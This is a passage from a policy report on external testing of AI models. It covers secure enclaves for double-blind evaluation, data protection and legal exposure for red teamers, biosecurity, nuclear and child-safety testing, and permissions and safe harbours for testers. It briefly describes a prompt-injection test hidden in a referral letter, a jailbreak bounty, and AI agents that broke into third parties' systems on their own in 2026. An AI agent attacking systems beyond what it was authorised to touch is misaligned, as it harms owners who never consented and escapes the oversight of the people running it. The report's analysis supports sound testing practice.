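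The chip's maker builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to produce a signature that anyone can check against the maker's published certificates. Whenever the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. The owner of the data centre could take the memory out and still be unable to read it. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key.

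Encryption would be useless if the software inside sent the questions to the developer. The chip therefore calculates and signs a hash of the software. This short fingerprint changes if anyone alters the program, and each side compares it with the fingerprint of the program it agreed to. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical result, any outsider can rebuild the program and confirm the match.

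Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They first inspect a program that will output only who is richer, then delete both balances and shut down. Once the chip's signature proves that the enclave is running that program, both can safely send in their balances.

Testing a model is harder, because the code on each side may be secret too. Trask and colleagues propose roughly the following procedure, which the hospital's specialists could use with the model's developer:

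1. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but cannot look inside.
2. Both sides check the signed fingerprint of the software.
3. If necessary, they exchange a dummy model and made-up questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
4. The developer uploads the model and the specialists upload their questions, each with the code needed to run them. Either side may black out secret passages.
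5. The software checks that the blacked-out passages use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding tables of numbers, and none that could send data elsewhere.
6. Each side reads the rest of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whomever both sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

With an enclave, neither the specialists nor the developer has to rely solely on a promise from the other. Some trust is still needed, because the chip's maker and the data centre's owner could defeat the enclave together, and a leak of the chip's secret numbers would also break it.

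### What the pilots achieved

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately small trial. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial did not hide the model's design, and neither side put any secrets at risk.

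In August 2026 the partners announced tests that used real confidential data. Two evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, while Google could see neither their questions nor the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased questions from the benchmark developer MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in the local context. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) think the method will matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or run by governments.

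The secrecy was weaker than the full procedure would provide. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only public components would have taken too much engineering. Google's services also signed and verified the software's fingerprint, and nobody outside Google could rebuild the exact version in use. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent to keep its questions hidden from the company. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that took part, disclose these gaps and plan to close them.

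The protection slows the hardware by less than 5%, though that figure comes from earlier work by the chipmaker Nvidia, not from the pilot. Development has been expensive. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck now. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure testing and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards, which could reduce how much each new pair of organisations has to negotiate.

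Size is a further obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model that ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. An observer who can't read the messages between those chips might still learn something about a model's design from their timing.

Enclaves also suit bounded tests better than open-ended ones. Both sides must approve the code before it runs, which is fairly easy with a fixed set of questions. A specialist who notices something odd and wants to try a different kind of test may have to wait for another approval. Secrecy can make faults harder to repair, because a developer that learns only its model's score does not know which answers to fix. If the developer cannot see the questions, it also cannot check its logs for a tester who is misusing a model that has no safeguards. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what the tester may take out of the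 enclave and when to tell the developer about a dangerous answer.

### Refusing access or setting conditions

The small number of known leaks through testers is weak evidence that testing is safe, because companies disclose few incidents and few testers have had access deep enough to leak much. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Even if none of those tests caused a leak, the rule used earlier for rare faults would show only that the risk was below about 3/30, or 10%, for each model, and a 10% chance of losing a leading model's weights would be far too high.

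Developers are therefore right to distinguish between losses they can contain and losses they can't. A company can close a tester's account if someone misuses it, but it can't get the model's weights back once someone has copied them, as Meta found with LLaMA. That is a good reason to refuse testers a copy of the weights, but a poor reason to refuse white-box testing through an interface, which doesn't give them a copy.

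Secrets about training are harder to protect, because people remember what they read. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outsiders may be unable to repeat a company's tests exactly when doing so would reveal sensitive methods or require infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. An enclave could solve part of this problem by running the tests without showing them to anyone. It would not help a tester who needs to understand how the company trained its model. In that case, a reading room and a contract are probably the best protection available. A company might reasonably withhold a document if a competitor could use it and the test doesn't require it.

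A developer can refuse one team of testers without refusing all of them. If the hospital's specialists can't protect a laptop, the developer should turn them away, but it could offer the same work to a better-protected team or let the specialists work on its premises. A developer that trusts thousands of its customers' employees with a powerful model needs a specific reason to consider ten screened testers too risky. It might have one if the testers wanted a version without safeguards, since a stolen login would then give a criminal access that no customer has. Even then, the developer could restrict the testers' use of that version to a supervised room.

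Conditions can become a refusal in practice if they take too long to meet. If legal review takes two months but the company releases the model after six weeks, outsiders will not have tested it before release. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common security standards. Evaluators could then prepare for the checks before a new model arrives, instead of negotiating them during the few weeks set aside for testing.

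## Rules for testers who handle sensitive data

Professional codes give testers much the same advice for all sensitive material, but the law treats each kind differently. Testers can often avoid real personal data by planting invented records. Those who work with dangerous biology rely mostly on voluntary agreements, and those who work with nuclear secrets need government clearance. Images of child sexual abuse are the hardest case, because making one to test a safeguard can be a crime, and testers in Britain and the United States do not yet appear to have a workable exemption.

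### What the professional codes share

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, last revised its code of ethics in 2018. The ACM expects members to avoid harm, collect only the personal information they need, keep confidences and disclose conflicts of interest. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the ethics of medical research to computer security. Its principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. The Menlo Report recognises that research on a computer system often affects people who never agreed to take part and whom the researchers cannot easily find. In the hospital's case, these are the patients whose conversations are in the logs.

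Security testers have more practical instructions. A template that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote for federal agencies in 2020 lets outside testers exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm that it exists. If they come across sensitive data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and show it to nobody else. A tester who finds that changing one digit in a web address brings up another patient's record should therefore stop after that record. The hospital can use its own systems to work out how many others were exposed.

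The rule that testers must stop at the first leak fits ordinary software better than it fits AI models. A faulty web address will probably fail the same way every time, but a chatbot may reveal a patient's details once and then refuse a thousand times. Stopping at the first leak shows that a leak can happen, but not how often. To measure the rate, a tester has to repeat the attack with data that can't hurt anyone.

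The codes are also weakly enforced. The ACM can expel a member, and ISC2, which certifies security professionals, can withdraw a certificate, but neither threat would worry the hospital's volunteers or the lawyer who did well in Gray Swan's contest. University ethics boards have more power over academics, but they review research on people, and a board may decide that attacking a chatbot doesn't qualify. The duties in the codes therefore bind most testers only if an organiser writes them into the rules of engagement.

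Organisers who copy confidentiality rules from a professional code should also copy the exceptions. Under the ACM's code, a member may take confidential evidence of lawbreaking to the appropriate authorities. A non-disclosure agreement without that exception could force a tester to choose between her contract and her profession's code.

### Personal data

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the hospital is in the EU, it is the controller of its patients' conversations. The four specialists are processors as long as they follow its instructions. Their contract must state what they will do with the data, for how long, and whether they will return or delete it afterwards. If they copied some conversations for their own study, they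 would become controllers and need their own legal grounds.

Independent researchers who decide alone what to test are controllers from the start, so they carry the most legal responsibility of any testers, usually without a legal department to help them.

Every controller needs a lawful basis. Companies often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to identify a lawful interest, show that they need the data to pursue it, and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. A public hospital can't use this basis for its official tasks, so it would probably rely on its public duties instead. Health data requires a further condition, such as explicit consent or the management of health services. The hospital could argue that checking the chatbot is part of managing its health service, but an outside researcher could hardly make the same argument.

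Before the specialists open a large set of medical conversations, the hospital must also carry out an impact assessment that describes the planned use of the data, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to patients and the measures against them. An open-ended test is hard to assess because nobody knows what the testers will want to look at. The hospital could choose the material in advance, for example by letting the specialists read 2,000 conversations, with names removed, in a supervised room, and look for whatever seems wrong.

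Data protection law can still apply after names are removed. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people in it, though it remains personal data for the organisation that holds the key. The ruling might help the specialists if the logs contained only blood pressure readings. But patients tell chatbots about their jobs, villages and rare diseases, and one conversation may contain enough to identify the patient.

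The safest course is to use invented data. The hospital could add a fictional patient to its booking system, with a made-up illness and appointment, and challenge testers to extract the details. Testers could attack the record ten thousand times and measure the failure rate without exposing anyone. The fake credit card number at DEF CON served the same purpose.

Fictional patients are less useful for testing what a model has memorised, because a model can only have memorised their details if the developer included them in the training data. Their questions are also tidier than those of real patients, and rarely include misspelled medicine names or a neighbour's diagnosis.

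The GDPR sets no standard period for keeping test data. The controller must delete the data once the stated purpose no longer requires it, and should be able to justify the deletion date it chooses. A tester can often keep the prompt, the time and the model version for years while deleting the reply within days. National regulators enforce these rules and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. US law has more gaps. A hospital would generally need a special contract with specialist testers before they saw its records, but federal health privacy law would not normally cover a volunteer who saw a record by accident.

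### When a model repeats a patient's details

A volunteer might ask a hospital's chatbot about lithium, and it might reply with a woman's full name and street and say that she started taking the drug after a breakdown in March. The volunteer should not ask the chatbot for more about her or look her up online to see whether she exists. He should note his prompt and the time, report them through the hospital's private channel, and black out her details in any copy he keeps. He can delete his copy once the hospital has found the conversation in its logs.

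The hospital then has to trace the information. If the chatbot took it from the booking system or from another patient's conversation, there has been a data breach. The hospital must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the woman if the risk to her is high, as it probably would be with psychiatric details. If the chatbot invented the story but the woman is real, the hospital has a different problem, because false statements about a real person are also personal data.

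A third possibility is that the model memorised the details during training. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract the data or obtain it through queries is insignificant, given all the means people are reasonably likely to use. The board advised regulators to consider how well the model resists known attacks, including attempts to make it repeat its training data.

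A developer that wants to call its model anonymous therefore needs red teaming, but the results could undermine that claim. One leak may not settle whether the model is anonymous, but repeated leaks could mean that the model itself contains personal data and that anyone who runs it has duties under the GDPR. The hospital could also be affected, since the board expects organisations that use someone else's model to check, as far as is appropriate, that the developer did not train it unlawfully.

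Somebody also has to confirm that the details are true. A member of the hospital's staff could check the woman's record in a minute, but the volunteer could do so only by invading her privacy further. Personal data therefore suits a mix of open and closed red teaming, in which anyone may find a leak but only a few authorised people investigate it.

### Dangerous biology

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for the genes of a known toxin or virus. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether AI tools for designing proteins could disguise such genes. The tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software often missed their genes. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked discreetly for ten months on a patch, which went to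 DNA companies around the world, before publishing its results in *Science* in October 2025.

The team's test data was itself a hazard, because a list of designs that had got past the software would help anyone trying to do the same. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts that some people urged full transparency so that others could reproduce and build on the work, while some wanted restraint in what was published. The team settled on tiered access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

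A researcher who wants the withheld material tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she plans to do with it. Biosecurity experts review the request, and if they approve it, she signs an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The team sorted the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were, so someone who needs only a summary does not receive the software. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and the plan allows another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

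IBBIS, not Microsoft, decides who may check Microsoft's work, which is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted for access to AI models. But the agreement is a private contract, and although IBBIS could act against a researcher who posted the designs online, it couldn't recover them. Reviewers who consider where an applicant works may also favour people at well-known institutions, a common complaint about developers' own access programmes.

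Testers of chatbots face the same difficulty when an attack succeeds, because a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more infectious is as dangerous as the explanation itself. One precaution is to ask about related knowledge and leave out the most dangerous steps. The designers of the multiple-choice biology questions that Che and colleagues used tried to do this. Another is to record only that an expert judged an answer correct, and to restrict access to the answer. Both precautions reduce what others can learn from the test. A high score on related questions does not prove that a model could guide someone through the whole process, and readers who can't see an answer have to trust the expert's judgment.

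### Nuclear secrets

The rules for information about nuclear weapons are much stricter. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about weapon design as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. It is unclear how a court would apply this to text written by an AI model. A tester without a security clearance could not rely on an official to confirm whether a model's answer was accurate, because the official's reply might be classified too.

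In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret environment. Staff with clearances could ask questions that Anthropic's employees were not allowed to see. The NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with the NNSA.

To get around this, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear technology from a harmless one, at a level of secrecy it could share with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. In August 2025 it reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations in a set of invented examples and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

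At that rate, the classifier would miss about one harmful conversation in 19. The rate for real users could be higher or lower, because real physics students, journalists and would-be bomb-makers may write quite differently from the invented examples. Outsiders also can't check whether the list of warning signs is complete. The arrangement shows that secret testing can produce something a developer can use without learning the secrets. But it depends on the government's willingness to take part, because no independent group could do the work without its permission.

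### Images of child sexual abuse in British law

In Britain it is a crime to make or possess a sexual image of a child, including one generated by AI. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that developers could be criminally liable for creating this material even when testing a model's safety. A developer who asks an image model for such a picture may therefore commit an offence if the filter fails. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said companies were either blocked by the law or at significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

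In November 2025 the government announced a remedy that would let technology firms and child safety charities examine models before release as "authorised testers", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. One likely candidate was the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images and has them removed. It had reported that AI-generated abuse images of children aged two or under rose from five in 2024 to 92 in 2025.

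The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is more limited than the announcement suggests, because it does not authorise anyone to test anything. Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, allows a minister to create a defence for authorised testers through regulations, and so far ministers do not appear to have made any. Before a company can rely on the defence, several things have to happen:

1. Ministers draft the regulations and consult the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland about the parts that concern them.
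2. Parliament approves the draft.
3. The minister authorises particular people or organisations, and may set conditions and charge a fee.
4. The testers keep to the conditions, which the minister can change, and the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

Parliament votes on the regulations but not on who receives an authorisation. The UK government argued that the list of testers would need to change quickly. It also worried that an authorised tester might ignore the safety conditions, so the regulations can make a breach a criminal offence punishable by a fine.

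If ministers use the power fully, testers could investigate whether somebody built or adapted a system to produce illegal material, and test whether an ordinary system can produce it. The defence could cover making an indecent image of a child, keeping it and showing it to a colleague. It could also cover extreme pornography, fake intimate images of adults and written advice on abusing children. The first version of the power applied only to systems for generating child abuse images. Hanson (2025), the minister responsible, set out the wider scope in a letter, *Crime and Policing Bill*.

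The list of offences has at least one odd gap, because it omits the Act's own new offences for pornography that depicts sex between relatives or sexual activity with a child under 16. Once those offences take effect, a tester who made such an image might have a defence to some charges but not to others. Ministers can add to the list, again with Parliament's approval.

Another part of the Act, not yet in force in August 2026, will make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator intended for child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. Testers who use fine-tuning have more reason for concern, because retraining an image model to see whether its safeguards survive would arguably count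 as adapting it for the forbidden use. The testing defence covers this offence and could protect them, but they would need an authorisation first.

People accused of the new offence will also be able to argue that they acted to prevent or investigate crime. But they would have to prove this to a jury, and few companies would ask an engineer to rely on that. The Act also leaves testing voluntary, so a developer that does not want to know what its model can produce does not have to apply.

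### The position in the United States and Germany

American law is less settled on the images and offers testers less protection. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images of non-existent children. Congress responded with a law that covers such images when they are legally obscene, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*. Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) examines the constitutional limits on prosecutions. Those limits offer testers little reassurance, because they can't know before running a prompt whether the model will produce an obscene image, a lawful one or the face of a real child.

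When Mithani (2025) surveyed the field in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, no federal law protected companies or researchers who tested for such material. Pfefferkorn told her that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do as they please. Engineers at Thorn, a non-profit that develops child protection technology, said they would test more if they knew which parts of testing were legally risky. They have to send some of their work to partners who are legally allowed to hold abuse images, and wait for an answer before they can fix anything.

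Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse material* records that Arkansas finished enacting its new law on 22 April 2025. The law, the Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1877* (2025), exempts images that an "interactive computer service" generates during good-faith adversarial testing. The exemption fits an online company much better than a researcher with a downloaded model on her laptop. It also gives no protection against federal charges, and neither would the exemption that OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks other states to adopt.

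Pfefferkorn would prefer a short federal law. According to Newser, she called for one again after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The Justice Department could instead promise publicly not to prosecute testers, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Private agreements with individual companies would be too slow for a whole industry. Offenders might also pose as testers, a risk Pfefferkorn suggests reducing by protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would be sensible, but it would exclude the independent outsiders who are most likely to test a company against its wishes.

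A Senate bill from July 2025 deals with an earlier stage, the training data. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training data* reported that the bill would encourage developers to find and remove known abuse images from their data, and would legally protect those who did so in good faith. Cleaner data would help, but developers would still not know from it what the finished model can make.

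*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026), whose authors include a cybercrime prosecutor, concludes that in Germany merely providing an image model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk over what users make with it. A researcher who releases a model for others to test might therefore be in legal danger even if she never generates an illegal image herself.

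### Testing without making the images

Most companies that test whether a model can generate child sexual abuse imagery try to do so without producing anything illegal. Thorn's approach is to test the component abilities separately. If a model can draw a child and can also draw a naked adult, Thorn assumes that it can combine the two. A tester can check both abilities with lawful pictures.

The inference is a reasonable basis for a warning but weak evidence that a model is safe. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that, in early results, a model could still draw a child wearing glasses even though about 94% of the images of children had been removed from its training data. Removing an ingredient may therefore not remove the ability. Testing ingredients separately also can't show whether a filter would block the combined request, so a company that passes such a test still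 doesn't know how its product would respond to an offender.

Illegal images can also appear when nobody has asked for them. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) advises companies to agree on a procedure before testing begins, including who will report the material. In the United States, reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. The coalition, an industry group, has written a standard form that companies can use to tell the centre that an image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. Otherwise, police could spend days looking for a nonexistent child.

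The coalition also fears that the public will misread the totals. Five hundred harmful images would be half of all results in a test of 1,000 attempts, but only 0.005% in a test of ten million. A company that searches harder will report more images and may look worse than a competitor that barely searched. The coalition's members stand to benefit from this argument, but it is correct. It supports publishing the number of attempts along with the number of failures.

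### What organisers owe their testers

The rules so far protect patients, children and the public from testers' mistakes. Testers need protection too, because they may spend weeks reading descriptions of torture or trying to provoke racist abuse. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* compares them to content moderators, some of whom have developed lasting psychological injuries from similar material. There is much less evidence about red teamers, and their work is more varied and often shorter, so nobody knows how common such injuries are among them.

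Research ethics usually starts with consent, which is easier to obtain for a bounded test. An organiser can tell a specialist that she will read 200 answers about self-harm, and she can refuse. In an open-ended test, neither knows what will come up, but the organiser can still describe the worst material that is likely, ask for consent again when the work changes direction, and let people skip a subject without giving a reason. In its early experiments, Anthropic told crowdworkers to stick to topics they felt able to handle.

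Pay affects how free testers are to stop. Someone who earns an hourly wage can close an upsetting conversation without losing money, but a contestant competing for a prize has a reason to carry on, and most contestants earn nothing. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home less than $2 an hour. They were helping to train a filter rather than attacking a model, but a company could easily use the same kind of workforce for red teaming. OpenAI recommends fair pay, informed consent and access to mental health support in its account of its outside testing.

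Software can also help testers by blurring images, showing them in grey or replacing them with a written description until a tester chooses to look. Teams can limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material and rotate people between subjects. Thorn includes wellness planning and staff protection in the safety services it sells to AI companies. These measures are standard advice in content moderation, but they don't address a tester's fear of prosecution. An organiser who asks people to look for "harmful content" should tell them plainly that some of it is illegal to keep, and specify which requests they must not make.

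Testers' own information also needs protection. The hospital's volunteers may type in their real symptoms because they know those best. The hospital would then hold their medical details, linked to their accounts, and would have to protect them as carefully as its patients' data. Telling volunteers to invent symptoms reduces the risk, but it may also remove some of the variety that made them useful as testers.

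### Whether open exercises can follow these rules

An open exercise can meet the rules on personal data if its organisers prepare well. They can use fictional patients, give volunteers a button that reports a leak and hides it at once, and have staff investigate. But they can't make every volunteer follow the rules, and in a group of 500, someone would very likely take a screenshot of a stranger's diagnosis. The chatbot should therefore have access to as few real records as possible during the exercise.

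When tests involve dangerous biology, organisers can restrict who takes part but still let testers choose their methods. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single jailbreak that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological dangers. Applicants had to pass a review and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI set the questions, but participants could choose how to attack the system. A fully public version might have attracted more ingenious attackers, but whoever succeeded would have had the jailbreak and the ten answers without being vetted or bound to secrecy.

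Testing with classified nuclear information can't be open to the public, since everyone involved needs a security clearance. Anyone can still test how a chatbot handles ordinary questions about reactors or radiation treatment, where the most likely fault is an unnecessary refusal.

An open contest to produce child abuse images would be indefensible even if the law allowed it. Organisers could not vet the entrants properly, and some people would enter for the images. The British defence will protect only those a minister has authorised, and it is not clear whether an authorised charity could extend its protection to volunteers. Contests about other subjects also carry a risk, because an image model can produce illegal pictures in response to an innocent request. Anyone who invites the public to test an image model should therefore filter its output before showing it, and decide beforehand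 who will report whatever the filter catches.

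## Who can authorise a test, and what protects the tester

A tester who handles patient records correctly can still lose her account or face a lawsuit if she had no permission to run the test. Only the system's owner can give that permission, unless a law compels access. Permission can come from a contract, a developer's terms of service, a public safe harbour or a statute. Contracts protect invited testers fairly well, while uninvited testers depend mostly on developers' voluntary promises, which often rule out a lawsuit but not an account ban.

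### Four sources of permission

The hospital's four specialists test under a contract, and its volunteers test under an invitation and the website's conditions of use. A researcher who tests the chatbot's underlying model from home can rely only on the developer's terms of service and any safe harbour the developer offers. A regulator may be able to rely on a statute instead of an invitation.

| Source | Who gives permission | What it covers | Main weakness |
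|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with rules of engagement | The system's owner, to named testers | Whatever the two sides write down, including privileged access | The owner chooses the testers and can limit what they publish |
| Terms of service | The developer, to every user | Ordinary use, but usually not attempts to get round safeguards | The developer can change the terms or close an account |
| Public safe harbour | The developer, to anyone who follows its rules | Good-faith research on systems the developer owns or controls | Other companies and public prosecutors can ignore it |
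| Statute | The legislature | Whatever the law names, such as a regulator's tests or a defence to a crime | Lawmakers have written few such rules for AI |

Much open-ended testing needs no special permission. A carer who asks a hospital's chatbot about crushing tablets into yoghurt is using it as the hospital intended, and so is a volunteer who writes to it in Somali. Problems start when a tester tries to provoke a bad answer, because most developers' terms forbid it. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often say they support independent research without explaining when it would break their rules.

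Some companies have worded their terms as threats. In 2023 Midjourney told users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Downloaded models can also come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended people's right to use the model if they used its outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

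In the United States, a developer might sue a tester under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking digital locks on copyrighted work. It is uncertain how either law applies to a cleverly worded prompt. But when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

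### Permission ends where ownership ends

The hospital owns its website and wrote the chatbot's instructions, but it rents the model from a developer, the booking software from a supplier and the servers from a cloud company. If a specialist hid an instruction in a referral letter to see whether the chatbot would delete other patients' appointments, the attack would run through all three companies' systems. The hospital can consent only for itself, so it needs written agreement from the others. For the booking software, it could instead ask the supplier for a separate test copy and fill it with invented patients.

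Safe harbours have the same limit. HackerOne runs programmes through which outsiders report flaws to its client companies. A client that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* tells researchers that it cannot authorise tests of third parties' AI systems and that its promise does not bind those third parties. OpenAI similarly requires tests involving MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, to respect the terms of whoever runs the tools.

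When a researcher's report also concerns another company, GitHub, which hosts software projects, passes on details only after notifying the researcher and getting that company's commitment not to take legal action against her. This protects someone who comes across another company's flaw while testing GitHub, but it doesn't authorise her to look for more.

AI agents make it harder to stay within these limits. A human tester chooses each system she attacks, but an agent with a goal and an internet connection may break into a third party's system on its own, as several did in 2026. The system's owner never agreed to the test, so the tester's contract with someone else is no defence against the owner's complaint.

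### What rules of engagement contain

A contract that merely allows "security testing" protects neither side well, because they may later disagree about what they meant. Sound rules of engagement settle at least these points:

- who is giving permission, with evidence that they own or control every system on the list
- which systems, versions and accounts the testers may attack, and which they must leave alone
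- which methods they may use (the hospital might allow jailbreaks and fake referral letters, but forbid hoax calls to nurses and floods of traffic that slow the site for patients)
- the dates, the hours and the maximum number of queries
- what any AI agent in the test can connect to, and who is watching it
- what testers must do if they come across personal data or illegal material
- who can stop the test, on what grounds, and a telephone number that somebody answers at night
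- what records both sides keep, so that the hospital can tell the test from a real attack in the same week
- who receives the findings, and what the testers may publish
- who can change the rules during the test, and how quickly

Longpre and colleagues suggest a shorter set of rules for outsiders without a contract. Testers should keep to the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, avoid disrupting services or harming users, and leave other people's data alone. Even an open-ended test can have these rules of engagement, because they restrict how testers behave without limiting what they ask. The hospital could fit them on one page for its 500 volunteers.

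The specialists' contract is more likely to list what they may do, so it needs a quick way to add to the list. If one named person can approve a new target within a day, a specialist can follow up on a finding without risking her protection.

### Conditions that evaluators set

Testers can also refuse to work without certain conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of third-party evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) in December 2025. It includes conditions on access, disclosure and independence.

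Charnock and colleagues quote AEF-1's requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". How much access is sufficient therefore depends on what is being tested. Someone testing whether a chatbot is polite may need only a chat window, while someone looking for suppressed knowledge may need to retrain the model. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator can both accept it and still disagree about what is sufficient. Accepting it would still save them some time, because they wouldn't have to negotiate every other term from the beginning.

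The standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is meant to meet this requirement. Transluce acknowledges that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following the policy, in which case it will try to keep to the policy's spirit. An evaluator can therefore meet the standard and still agree to limits on what it can publish.

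The rules on independence have drawn the most criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they test, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He also objects that the rules are too weak on relationships with family and friends, and that they let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

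Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented family. Andy and his sister start an AI company with money from their father. Andy gives his sister his shares and leaves to set up an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While Andy is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

The story combines several gaps in one extreme case and isn't evidence that anything like it has happened. The forum could close some of these gaps by adding a waiting period between jobs and a rule about relatives. It could do much less about Andy's other worry, that an unfavourable report would mean no invitation to test the next model. A standard for evaluators cannot remove that pressure while the developer decides whom to invite.

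The AI Evaluator Forum set out stricter conditions in September 2026, after the heads of several large AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and would bar frontier AI companies from owning or governing these evaluators or having other significant business with them. Payment could not depend on the findings, and the evaluators would have full editorial control. Each company should also admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. Having several evaluators would help with Andy's problem, since a company that dropped one for a harsh report would have to explain why it kept the others.

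### Lawsuits and account bans

Uninvited testers can't negotiate conditions, so Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two public promises to all of them. One is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the published rules. The developer would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. If somebody else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

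Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, review requests for research access independently and promptly, and offer an appeals process. It would also restore the accounts of researchers it had penalised by mistake, and would not limit research just because the results might hurt its business.

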